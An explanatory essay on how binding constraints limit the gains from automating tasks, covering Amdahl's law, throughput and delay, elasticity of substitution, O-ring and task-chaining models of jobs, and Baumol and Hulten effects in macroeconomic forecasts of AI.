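# Finding the binding constraint before predicting what automating a task will change

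## What it means for a task to be the binding constraint

Almost every product or service takes several tasks, and automating one of them improves the final result only to the extent that the task was limiting it. The step or input that limits the result at a given moment is called the binding constraint, or bottleneck. Engineers use the idea to lay out factories and design computers, and economists use it to estimate how a new technology will affect output and growth.

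A hypothetical insurance company takes 20 days to process a claim, from the customer's first call to the money reaching the bank. Assessment takes 4 of those days, and in that step an employee decides whether the policy covers the loss and how much to pay. The company then buys software that assesses claims instantly and without mistakes. Assessment now takes no time, but the customer still waits 16 days, so the process is only 1.25 times as fast as before (20 ÷ 16).

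The same sum works for any process whose steps follow one another. Call p the share of the total time that the automated task used to take, here 4/20 or 0.2. Full automation leaves 1 − p of the time, so

speed-up = 1/(1 − p).

If the machine does the task N times faster rather than instantly, the speed-up is 1/((1 − p) + p/N). Software that doubled the pace of assessment would cut the claim from 20 days to 18, and software ten times as fast as the employee would cut it to 16.4. Even infinitely fast software would save less than half a day more. To halve the customer's wait, the company would have to automate steps that take up at least half of the 20 days, however fast the software is.

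### Where the formula comes from, and when it misleads

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967). Many designers then expected the next great gains to come from linking processors to work side by side. Amdahl answered that about 40 percent of the instructions a computer executed were housekeeping, meaning moving and organising data, and that this share had hardly changed in ten years. The housekeeping had to happen in sequence, so extra processors could not share it. A special-purpose machine might cut the 40 percent by half but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. This limited the machine to five to seven times the speed of sequential processing. The lower figure comes from halving 40 percent to get 20 percent, since 1/0.2 is 5.

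Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work stays fixed, which it often does not. John Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported on three physics programs that Sandia National Laboratories had run on 1,024 processors. The sequential part took between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the time. With those shares, the law limits the speed-up to 250 in the best case and 125 in the worst, however many processors are used. Sandia got between 1,016 and 1,021 because scientists with a bigger machine usually run a more detailed simulation in about the same time, rather than running the old problem faster, and nearly all the extra work falls on the part that processors can share. The speed-up then compares the big machine's time with the time one processor would have needed for the bigger problem.

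So the correction holds where people want more of what automation makes easier to produce. The insurance company might use automated assessments to examine each claim five times as thoroughly, which is a gain if better decisions are worth money. But a customer with a burst pipe wants only one claim paid, so the ceiling still applies for that customer.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models people working with AI agents using Amdahl's equation, with agents in place of processors. The share of a job that is new enough to need human thought limits how much the agents can speed it up. This is an assumption, and the paper's simulations test only whether its consequences follow. They don't test whether the human share stays the same as agents improve, and most of the disagreement about AI and bottlenecks is over that question.

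A different trap is to list the visible tasks and forget the time between them. The management consultant Michael Hammer (1990), in *Reengineering Work*, cited an insurer at which an application spent 22 days in process while employees worked on it for 17 minutes. Counting eight-hour days, that is under 0.2 percent of the time, so a machine that did all the human work instantly would have saved the applicant 17 minutes. At another insurer, Mutual Benefit Life, an application could pass through 30 steps, 5 departments and 19 people, and usually took 5 to 25 days. The company gave each application to a single case manager, with software to help with all the steps, and the average fell to between two and five days. Computers mattered a good deal here, because without them one person could not have done the whole job. But most of the old delay had come from passing information between departments,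 and the redesign removed the passing. (Hammer ran a consultancy and chose cases that had gone well, so the figures tell us what was possible and little about what was usual.)

### How much gets through in a day

The company also cares about how many claims it settles. Suppose intake staff can register 100 claims a day, assessors can decide 60, and the payments team can pay 70. The company settles 60 a day. If it automates intake so that it can register a million claims a day, it still settles 60, and the only change is that the assessors' backlog may grow faster. If it automates assessment instead, even unlimited assessment capacity raises output by only 17 percent, to 70 a day, because payment becomes the binding constraint.

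If the company instead automates payment first, output doesn't change. If it automates payment after assessment, output rises from 70 to 100 claims a day, the most that intake can handle. The same payment software therefore adds either nothing or 30 claims a day, depending on whether the company has already automated assessment. A careful trial of the software before assessment is automated would correctly find no effect, but a conclusion that the software is useless would be wrong once it is.

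Operations management courses teach the rule with factories. In an example from Seoul National University's *Understanding the Supply Process*, a hot-dog plant has ovens that can cook 5,000 hot dogs a minute and peeling machines that can handle 5,600. Every other step is faster still, so the ovens are the bottleneck. Doubling the ovens would raise output by only 12 percent, because the peelers would then be the bottleneck.

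The bottleneck need not be the step with the lowest capacity, or any step at all. If only 50 claims a day come in, the insurer's three departments all have slack and the number of claims is the constraint. When cases take different routes, the bottleneck depends on each step's capacity compared with the work that reaches it. In an example from Seoul National University, an office that processes job applications can check 6 applicants an hour with university staff and 12 with former employers. The employer checks are the bottleneck, because 14 applicants an hour need one and only 3 need a university check.

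### Delay and throughput

A process can have one binding constraint for how long each case takes (delay) and a different one for how many cases come out per day (throughput). Helmut Dietl (2024), in a lecture at the University of Zurich, gave the example of a tunnel that takes 40 minutes to drive through. With 2 cars inside at any time, one comes out every 20 minutes, and with 20 inside, one comes out every 2 minutes. Throughput is ten times higher, but each trip still takes 40 minutes.

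An example in Georgia Tech's lecture slides *Flow Time & Capacity Analysis* shows both limits in one workshop. The product has a base and a roof. After a first step of 10 time units, one branch punches the base (30), forms it (6) and subassembles it (13), while another punches the roof (22) and forms it (12). Then come assembly (10) and inspection (36). Delay depends on the longest path, which engineers call the critical path. Here it is the base path, which takes 105 units, compared with 90 for the roof path. Throughput depends on the slowest step, which is inspection if each step has one station, so one product comes out every 36 units.

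Suppose a machine now punches the base instantly. Punching took 30 of the 105 units, so Amdahl's law, which assumes that all the steps come one after another, predicts a total of 75 and a speed-up of 1.4. The total actually falls only to 90, a speed-up of 1.17, because the work now has to wait for the roof, which used to be ready early. Throughput does not change, since inspection still takes 36 units. Faster inspection would have improved both total time and throughput.

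In the insurance company, suppose that 12 of the 16 days that remain after automation are spent waiting for a repair shop's estimate. The wait makes every claim take longer, but it doesn't limit how many claims the company can process, because a thousand of them can wait at once. Chasing repair shops would therefore shorten the delay without raising throughput. However, a lasting shortage of capacity also causes delay, which is one reason people inside an organisation often misjudge what is slowing them down. If 65 claims arrive each day and the assessors can decide 60, the queue grows by 5 a day, and after 60 days a new claim has five days' work ahead of it.

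### Complements, substitutes and the cases between

Capacity limits of this sort arise because registering a claim is no use unless somebody also assesses and pays it. Economists call such tasks complements, because more of one is of little use without more of the other. Tasks are substitutes when one can replace the other. Most pairs fall somewhere in between, and the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), indicates where. According to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*, John Hicks (1932) and Joan Robinson (1933) independently introduced it to measure how easily one input, such as machinery, can replace another, such as labour. Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that if one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, buyers use σ percent more of it relative to the other.

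At σ = 0 the proportions are fixed. Left and right shoes are the standard example, because nobody buys more left shoes than right ones, however cheap left shoes become. The three-department insurer is also in this category. Each claim needs one intake, one assessment and one payment, so the insurer has a hard bottleneck.

At the other extreme, σ is infinite and the inputs are perfect substitutes. For example, if two brands of assessment software reach identical decisions, the company buys only the cheaper one. Neither input can become a bottleneck, because a shortage of one doesn't reduce output as long as there is enough of the other.

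When σ = 1, a 10 percent fall in the relative price of one task leads people to use about 10 percent more of it relative to the rest, so its share of spending stays the same. Doing more of one task always raises total output, without limit, but each additional unit adds less. If a task takes a fifth of all spending and its output rises a thousandfold, total output rises about fourfold.

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. If every task but one were infinitely abundant, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. Economists call this weak-link production, and *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds its model of automation on it. The O-ring model, a related but stricter model, applies the idea to the quality of work inside a firm.

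"Substitution" can mean that a machine replaces a person at a given task, or that more of one task makes up for less of another, and arguments about AI often confuse the two. In the model of Jones and Tonetti, a machine and a worker are perfect substitutes within each task, but the tasks themselves are complements. The same is true of the invented insurer, where software replaces the assessor completely but no quantity of assessments will pay a claim. Trammell and Korinek note that σ may also change over time. Mutual Benefit Life suggests one way this can happen, since a company that reorganises its work also changes which tasks depend on which.

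### The task and the headline outcome

For the insurer, it is easy to separate the output of a task (claims assessed per day) from the result that customers and owners care about (claims settled per day or days until payment). That result is the headline outcome, the final result a prediction is about. In drug development, medicines approved are a headline outcome, while candidate molecules found are the output of a task. People easily confuse the two in public argument, partly because task output is much easier to measure.

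In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Fiona Chen and James Stratton (2026) followed 718 software firms as they adopted AI coding assistants and agents at different times. Both tools made programmers more productive at coding, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output. The share of a task's gain that shows up in the headline outcome, here software output, is called its pass-through. With the agents, problems arose in code review, where colleagues check a change before accepting it. Reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

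Over longer periods, one input can improve far more than overall productivity does. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but that nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. Timothy Taylor, in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), compares the economy to a car in which some parts could probably stand 300 miles an hour, but which can go only as fast as its other parts allow.

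How much an improvement in one task changes the headline outcome has to be worked out case by case, and it is hard to predict. For the invented insurer, one line of arithmetic is enough because the example gives the time and capacity of every step. Nobody has such a list for drug discovery, let alone a national economy. Even a complete list would go out of date, because people work hardest on whatever is holding them up. Amdahl conceded as much in 1967. He wrote of the remaining bottlenecks, "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks," but he also noted that engineers had overcome one obstacle after another, though it was hard to foresee how they would overcome the next.

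## Models of a single job or firm: O-ring production and chains of tasks

In the invented insurer, each department did one step, so software for the assessors left the intake staff working as before. But in most jobs, one person does several tasks. When a machine takes over one of them, the person has more time for the others and may do them better. Standard estimates of AI's effect on jobs leave this out. They assign each task separately to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper, and add up the results. Economists who think this is a mistake usually start from a theory that Michael Kremer published in 1993.

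### Kremer's O-ring model

Kremer named the theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, a firm's output is the product of the qualities of all its tasks, where quality means the chance that a worker does the task properly. If workers do each of ten tasks properly 95 percent of the time, the firm produces 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, of what it would with perfect work. Perfecting one task raises that only to 0.63. Perfecting nine raises it to 0.95, and the tenth task then accounts for the whole shortfall.

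Perfecting each task raises output by the same 5 percent, but output is higher each time, so the first task adds 0.03 and the tenth adds 0.05. In 2015 the labour economist David Autor applied this to automation. He argued that when a machine makes some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, quotes the passage.

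Kremer was mainly interested in wages and in who works with whom. Suppose two firms need two workers each, and of the four workers available, two have quality 0.9 and two have quality 0.5. Two mixed pairs produce 0.45 each, or 0.90 in total, while pairing like with like produces 0.81 and 0.25, or 1.06 in total. So a firm that already has good workers gains the most from hiring another good one and can outbid the rest. Small differences in skill also compound. A firm whose ten workers get their tasks right 99 percent of the time produces 51 percent more than one whose workers get them right 95 percent of the time, so it can pay them more. Kremer used this to explain why wages within a firm tend to be high together or low together, and why wages differ so much between rich and poor countries.

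The explanation works better for firms than for countries. In the Empiricrafting podcast episode *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin found the logic strong for individual workers and fairly strong for firms. They doubted that it is the main reason countries differ, because institutions and natural resources matter so much. Fradkin pointed out that some teams are exceptions, since basketball's best players are spread over many clubs. Benzell added that there are now several ways to reach space, each with its own weak link, so no single weak link matters as much as the O-ring did.

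### When a machine takes one task from a worker

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's multiplication to the tasks inside one person's job. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* describes their model, in which the job's output is the product of the qualities of its tasks. The worker has a fixed number of hours, and the quality of each task they do is their skill times the hours they spend on it. For any task, the firm can instead rent a machine that does it at a set quality and takes none of the worker's time.

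Suppose a job has four tasks, and a worker of skill 1 has one unit of time, so the quality of each task equals the time spent on it. The worker does best by spending a quarter of the time on each task, and output is the product of the four qualities, (1/4)⁴ or 1/256. If a machine of quality m takes over one task, the worker can spend a third of the time on each of the other three, and output becomes m × (1/3)³, or m/27. This exceeds 1/256 whenever m is above about 0.105. The worker did the task at a quality of 0.25, so, leaving aside the rent, a machine less than half as good as the worker can be worth using. If the machine matches the worker's 0.25, output rises to about 2.4 times its original level, and all of the gain comes from the extra time the worker spends on the other three tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this effect of reallocating time the focus mechanism.

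The same arithmetic covers further machines of the same quality:

| Tasks automated | Worker's time on each remaining task | Output | Output if m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/256 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 1/3 | m/27 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 1/2 | m²/4 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 1 | m³ | 0.125 |
| 4 | none | m⁴ | 0.063 |

The value of m needed to raise output increases with each task automated. A second machine raises output if m is above 0.15, a third if it is above 0.25, and a fourth only if it is above 1. By that point, with three tasks automated, the worker spends all their time on the last one and does it four times as well as at the start.

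Rent can make a firm adopt several machines at once. Suppose each machine rents for 0.03, in the same units as output, and m is 0.5. One machine adds 0.015 and costs 0.03, two add 0.059 and cost 0.06, and three add 0.121 and cost 0.09. A firm that tried only one machine would correctly find that it loses money, even though renting three is profitable. As the machines gradually improve from a low level, this firm rents none until m reaches about 0.455 and then rents three at once. Gans and Goldfarb conclude more generally that automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so firms may have to adopt in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly.

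### Wages, headcount and exposure indices

Gans and Goldfarb also find that labour income can rise under partial automation, because the machines raise the value of the tasks that only the worker still does. That finding is little help in predicting how many workers the firm will employ. Imas gives the example of a firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each can now make ten and customers want no more calculators than before, nine workers lose their jobs. If a lower price brings in enough new customers, the firm hires more workers.

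Imas also argues that the number of tasks in a job matters. A firm that spends $10 million to automate one task out of twenty still needs someone for the other nineteen. If only that task is left, the same $10 million saves the whole wage. So a job can become more valuable for years and then disappear quickly. Long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, are therefore more at risk in Imas's view than management consultants, whose job has seven or eight tasks that depend on one another. Freund (2026) gets a similar pattern from a model of the whole labour market in which a job's output is again a weighted product of its tasks. In the model, moderate exposure to AI benefits workers on average and high exposure harms them, though results vary widely within an occupation.

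An exposure index scores a job by the share of its tasks that AI could do. The best-known index, from the 2023 paper *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, counts a task as exposed if AI would at least halve the time it takes. By that measure, about 80 percent of American workers could see AI affect at least a tenth of their tasks, and 19 percent could see it affect half or more. Imas notes that the index was meant to show where AI could play a part in a job, but that many readers take "80 percent exposed" to mean that 80 percent of the job will disappear.

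Gans and Goldfarb go further and say that indices of this kind will overstate displacement when tasks are complements, because they add up tasks whose contributions multiply. An index would score the four-task job at 25 percent after one task became automatable, yet the same person still works the same hours and produces 2.4 times as much. But this result is about the content of the job. If customers wanted no more output than before, the firm could meet their demand with 42 percent of its workers, a cut of 58 percent rather than 25 percent. So the claim about displacement holds only if customers also buy much more or will pay for better work.

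An exposure index also doesn't distinguish between kinds of tasks. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts ride-hailing, where technology removed the driver's expertise and left the labour, with accounting, where it removed the supporting tasks and left the expertise. Two such jobs could have the same score. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, accepts exposure measures as a guide to where to look, then asks whether the exposed tasks are peripheral or essential and whether workers can use the freed time to do the remaining tasks better.

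### Do the tasks in a job really multiply?

The results are sensitive to the assumption that task qualities multiply. If one task has zero quality, output is zero, but otherwise doubling the quality of one task doubles output, however poor the others are. This is the case where the elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1. In Kremer's version, the gain from improving a task is limited because no task can be done better than perfectly.

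Suppose instead that a job is only as good as its worst task, which is the σ = 0 case. The four-task worker starts with an output of 0.25. With a machine on one task, the worker can bring the other three up to a third, so output is the lower of the machine's quality m and a third. A machine of quality 0.105 now cuts output to 0.105, and a machine as good as the person adds nothing. Even a perfect machine raises output by only a third, from 0.25 to 0.33.

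The size of the gain also depends on the choice of scale. When four qualities multiply, doubling all of them raises output sixteenfold. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) models a two-task job with a formula that takes the square root of the product when its parameter σ is 1, so doubling both skills only doubles output. Taking the fourth root in the four-task job leaves the break-even point at 0.105 but reduces the gain at equal quality from 2.4 times to 1.24 times. A mediocre machine can therefore be worth having under either scale, but the large multiples depend on leaving out the root.

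Benzell and Myers also show that the output gap between workers can shrink and then grow as one tool improves. Suppose a strong worker has skills of 3 and 6 on two tasks and a weak worker has skills of 1 and 2. With the square-root formula, they produce 4.2 and 1.4, a gap of 2.8. A tool that does the first task at level 3 helps only the weak worker, and the gap falls to 1.8. At level 12 both workers use the tool, but the strong worker's higher second skill is now multiplied by 12 instead of 3, and the gap widens to 3.6. An experiment with the level 3 version would have suggested that the tool makes workers more equal.

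Another doubt is whether time saved on one task makes a person better at another, as the focus mechanism requires. Benzell objected on the podcast that if basketball stopped rewarding height, a tall player could not turn the spare height into agility. Fradkin replied that a podcaster who no longer has to edit has more time to prepare and to find better guests. The reply is convincing where quality depends on attention, as with a lawyer's strategy or a difficult diagnosis, and less so where it depends on talent. Workers may also take the saved time as leisure, or they may work longer. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, a 2026 paper by Gans, drops the assumption of fixed hours and lets workers put unpaid time into tasks they enjoy. It concludes that two jobs with the same payroll can then involve different amounts of work.

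### Chains of adjacent steps

Unlike in the O-ring models, the order of tasks is central in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026). Each unit of output requires every step, in fixed proportions. A person can do a step by hand, or give it to AI and check the result. They can also give AI a run of adjacent steps, called an AI chain, and check only the last one. For example, a data scientist might decide what question to ask, have AI find the data, analyse it and draft the report, then check the report and present it.

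If the AI fails anywhere in the chain, the worker tries again. The expected cost is therefore the time to check the last step, divided by the chance that the AI gets every step right. The paper works an example with three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check AI once | Chance AI succeeds | Cheapest on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | by hand, 25 |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 | by hand, 6 |
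| C | 8 | 4 | 0.90 | AI, 4.4 |

If the firm picks the cheapest method for each step separately, a person does step B and the total is 35.4. If it gives AI all three steps, the total is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), or 15.6. The firm does better giving B to AI, even though AI fails at it 70 percent of the time, because giving B to a person would mean stopping to check or redo the work on either side.

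This depends on the model's assumptions that checking the result of three steps takes no longer than checking the result of one, and that the check catches every failure. If the check took 9.1 units instead of 4, the chain would take as long as the step-by-step arrangement. Demirer and colleagues note that chaining would still save time if each added step required some extra checking, as long as that took less time than the step itself would. But reviews took longer at the software firms Chen and Stratton followed once the firms used agents, so the extra checking time may be large.

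The position of the steps AI can do matters, as well as their number. Suppose a workflow has four steps. Two take 6 units each by hand, and AI succeeds at them 30 percent of the time. The other two take 8 units each by hand, and AI succeeds at them 70 percent of the time. If the two kinds of step alternate, the plan with the lowest total uses no AI and takes 28 units. If the two steps AI is better at are next to each other, AI does both with one check, and the total falls to 24.2. Both workflows would get the same score on an exposure index.

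Gains also come unevenly as AI improves. In a two-step example, the firm uses no AI until the AI's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches 0.5. Above that, it uses AI for the easier step. At about 0.92 it chains the two steps, and the savings from each further improvement jump because the firm can skip checks. Gans and Goldfarb's model has a similar jump, but it comes from refocusing the worker's time.

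To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which tasks AI could do, which it was doing, and in what order people did them. They took the first from the human ratings in the *GPTs are GPTs* project and the second from Anthropic's records of how people used its chatbot, Claude. For the order, they had a language model arrange the tasks in O\*NET, the US database that lists the tasks of more than 850 occupations but doesn't put them in sequence. They also used 525 business processes that practitioners had written down in sequence, though matching tasks to these steps lost much of the information about AI.

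Tasks done by AI came in runs more often than in 1,000 random reshufflings. The runs were short, averaging 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 steps in the business processes, so most AI work was a single task with a check after it. A task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done by AI if a neighbouring task was, after controls for the kind of occupation or activity. That increase is sizeable, since AI did only 13 percent of the O\*NET tasks, but it vanished two positions away.

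The evidence on scattered tasks is mixed. Among the documented business processes, those whose exposed steps were more scattered used AI for a smaller share of their steps, after controlling for how much was exposed. In the occupations, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to how accurately the tasks were ordered, which is plausible because a language model guessed the order of the occupations' tasks. They describe all these results as associations. Neighbouring tasks may resemble each other in ways the controls miss, and the chatbot records come from a fairly early stage of use.

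### Whether the tasks stay in one job

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker freed from one task keeps the rest. A firm might instead split the job, and much of the disagreement about these models is over how much that would cost. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks in which AI can either help with one of them or do it alone and leave the other to a person. When separating the tasks is cheap, the bundle is weak. AI does one task, the human job narrows, and if demand doesn't grow much, AI substitutes for labour as usual. When separation is expensive, AI improves the work and the person still delivers the whole service. The bundle matters because "labour markets price jobs, not tasks," as Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* puts it.

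Garicano and colleagues agree with Gans and Goldfarb that exposure alone is a poor guide, but they make the worker's protection depend on how hard it is to split up the job's tasks, which the O-ring formula leaves out. According to Princeton's notes on a talk by Garicano, the real threat to workers is this unbundling rather than automation. If coordination gets cheaper, jobs are stripped down, more people can do them, and the pay premium collapses.

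Learning can be a reason to keep tasks bundled together. In Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation*, doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few of these tasks raises output only a little, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks raises output more, because the firm can then use the machines fully.

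Coordination can also be the binding constraint. In Demirer and colleagues' model, the firm chooses how to divide tasks into jobs. Broad jobs raise wages because the firm pays for all the required skills the whole time, while narrow jobs add the cost of handing over work. For example, a professor is paid a professor's wage to wipe the board because finding someone else in the middle of a lecture would take longer. AI reduces the skill that broad jobs require, which favours broad jobs, but it also makes handovers cheaper, which favours narrow ones. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger.

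According to one version of Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), a study that holds job boundaries fixed can misjudge the effect of AI on wages in either direction, and only data on how jobs changed can show which. In another version, a machine with standardised interfaces splits a job, while one that needs the worker's knowledge of the context tends to widen it. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans concedes that no single model will fit every setting.

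An economy may be able to substitute one task for another even if no single firm can. In the chaining model, each firm needs checking labour and manual labour in fixed proportions, but firms differ in how well they use AI. When checking labour becomes cheaper, production becomes worthwhile for a different set of firms, so the economy's mix of labour shifts although no firm has changed its own. Under further assumptions, Demirer and colleagues show that total output follows a standard formula with a single σ, which they assume to be below 1. The formula doesn't separately represent how each workplace arranges its steps, so that arrangement can't be recovered from economy-wide data.

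## Models of the whole economy: cost shares, Baumol and the elasticity of substitution

In a whole economy, workers can move to whatever activity is holding output back. This eases the bottleneck, but it also draws more and more people into the work that machines have not improved. William Baumol (1967) analysed this in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, using a model of two activities that pay the same wage. Productivity grows steadily in one and never changes in the other.

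Suppose a hundred workers make cups and saucers, which people always use in equal amounts. Each worker can make one of either in a day, so 50 work on each and the economy produces 50 sets. A machine then lets one worker make ten cups a day. If nobody changed jobs, there would be 500 cups and only 50 saucers. So workers move until the amounts match, with about 91 on saucers and 9 on cups. Output is then about 91 sets a day, 82 percent more than before. Even if cups needed no labour, a hundred workers could make only 100 saucers, so output could at most double.

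In Baumol's model, growth slows as workers leave the improving activity, because output grows at that activity's rate of improvement multiplied by its share of workers. If cup-making improves by 5 percent a year, output grows by 2.5 percent a year at the start. After 46 years, when the tenfold gain is complete, output grows by less than 0.5 percent a year. Since everyone earns the same wage, spending moves with the workers, and saucers go from half of all spending to 91 percent. This is the Baumol effect, in which slowly improving activities take a growing share of spending and work as the others get cheaper.

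Baumol was thinking of services in which the labour is itself the product, such as teaching or live music. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour, and few listeners would want that cut. But he didn't expect all such activities to grow. People kept paying for college as it became more expensive, while fine hand-worked furniture had already become a luxury and the great houses that needed many servants had almost disappeared. If people spend a constant share of their income on each good (σ = 1), no workers move between sectors, and less of the unimproved good is produced relative to the other.

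Nordhaus, in *Baumol's Diseases*, found in US industry data for 1948 to 2001 that prices rose and output fell in the stagnant industries, relative to the rest. Buyers cut back somewhat on what became more expensive, so the assumption of no substitution (σ = 0, as with cups and saucers) is too strict for the economy as a whole.

### Cost shares and Hulten's theorem

Forecasters rarely know which things people use in fixed proportions, but they can look up what people spend, and a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978 uses spending to predict the effect of a productivity gain. If one activity becomes slightly more productive, total factor productivity (TFP, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain) rises by the size of the gain times the activity's sales as a share of GDP. For a single task, the equivalent is its share of total cost. The rule works because,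 in competitive markets, firms buy each input until the last unit is worth exactly its price, so their spending on an input measures how much output depends on it. Daron Acemoglu's forecast of a modest effect from AI starts from this rule.

In the cup economy, cups begin with half of all spending, so the rule correctly predicts that a 1 percent gain in cup-making will raise output by 0.5 percent. For a 10 percent gain, it predicts 5 percent, and the true figure is 4.8. For a tenfold gain, an increase of 900 percent, it predicts 450 percent, and the true figure is 82. The error grows because the share of spending that goes to cups shrinks as cups get cheaper. After the tenfold gain, that share is 9 percent, and a further 1 percent gain adds only 0.09 percent to output. The rule is accurate for small gains at any point if one uses the current share, but applying the starting share to a large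 gain gives a badly wrong answer.

In EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021), David Baqaee compares US electricity production with the retailer Walmart. Each has sales of roughly 3 percent of GDP, so they are equally important under Hulten's theorem. But if electricity became scarce, its price and its share of spending would rise sharply, while if Walmart faltered, customers would shop elsewhere and its share would fall. How the share changes shows how inaccurate the theorem will be. With electricity, a loss does more harm than an equal gain does good. Jones therefore sees a danger that somebody could use AI to break one weak link, such as the financial system, and do a great deal of damage.

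*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) estimates the correction for the US economy. The correction almost triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. The growing share of slow-improving bottleneck industries took 20 percentage points off cumulative TFP growth between 1948 and 2014.

### The task-based model

Most growth models of automation replace the two goods with a long list of tasks. Joseph Zeira (1998) began this line of work, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2018) developed it, and Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) applied it to AI. In the version that Jones and Tonetti use, total output Y depends on the amounts Y₁, Y₂ and so on of the tasks, with weights α for their importance:

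Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula is easier to read at σ = 0.5, where it becomes Y = 1/(α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + …). A scarce task has a large term, which lowers output. If a task becomes unlimited, its term falls to zero but the other terms remain, so output stays finite, as it does whenever σ is below 1.

As machines improve and wages rise, firms move more tasks from people to machines. The switch adds nothing to output if it happens smoothly, because firms switch at the point where the two cost the same. The gain comes later, because the task is now done by machines, which improve quickly. Automation also spreads the existing machines over more tasks and concentrates workers on fewer, so when σ is below 1, each worker becomes more valuable and each machine less valuable.

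### Infinite productivity in some of the tasks

Jones and Tonetti use this formula to ask how much GDP would rise if machines did some group of tasks infinitely well. Call s the share of all spending that now goes to those tasks. In a competitive economy, a group's share of spending equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. Infinite productivity wipes out the group's terms, so the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its old size. Output is that sum raised to the power σ/(σ−1), so it is multiplied by

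(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. With σ = 0.5, the formula gives 1/0.98, so infinitely productive software would add about 2 percent to GDP. Jones and Tonetti also consider all the work that somebody could do remotely at a computer. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and they suppose that half of labour's share, or a third of GDP, goes to such work.

The result depends on what happens to the people and machines that used to do the automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti hold the output of all other tasks fixed, so the people released add nothing elsewhere. Under that assumption, infinitely cheap cups would add nothing to the cup economy, whereas in Baumol's model the workers move to saucers and output doubles. If everything released moved to the remaining tasks and was equally useful there, the multiplier would instead be (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ)). At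 σ = 0 this equals 1/(1 − s), which is Amdahl's formula. The last column of the table uses this multiplier.

| σ | Gain in GDP: software (2%) | Gain: a third of GDP | Gain: a third of GDP, if freed workers and machines move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% | 72% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 406% |

Jones and Tonetti report 18 percent where the table has 19. Their version suits the first years after a sudden change, before laid-off programmers have become nurses, for example. The last column is closer to what happens after decades, though it is too optimistic if people are less productive in their new work.

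Most of the gain arrives well before productivity is infinite. With σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in the output of that third of the economy raises GDP by 43 percent, and any further increase can add at most 7 points. So when σ is low, forecasters should focus less on how good AI gets at the tasks it already does than on how many tasks it takes over. The 2 percent figure for software can mislead for the same reason, because it covers only the tasks that software does now. If cheap software lets machines take over bookkeeping or logistics, those tasks belong in s as well.

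### Three long-run cases

The share s can keep growing, and Jones and Tonetti distinguish three ways this could end.

People might always have to do some tasks, say 5 percent of them. Jones and Tonetti's candidates include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten classroom. By their formula, infinite productivity in the other tasks, which account for 95 percent of spending, would multiply output by 3.6 at σ = 0.3 and by 20 at σ = 0.5. After this one-time gain, nearly all spending goes to the remaining tasks, and the economy grows only as fast as people get better at them.

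If machines come to do every task within a finite time, no scarce human task is left to limit output. Output then depends on machines alone, and growth speeds up without limit because part of the output goes into making more machines while the machines themselves keep improving. Aghion, Jones and Jones had this case in mind when they made full automation the condition for explosive growth. The reason, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is that fast progress in some tasks cannot keep total output growing while essential tasks lag behind.

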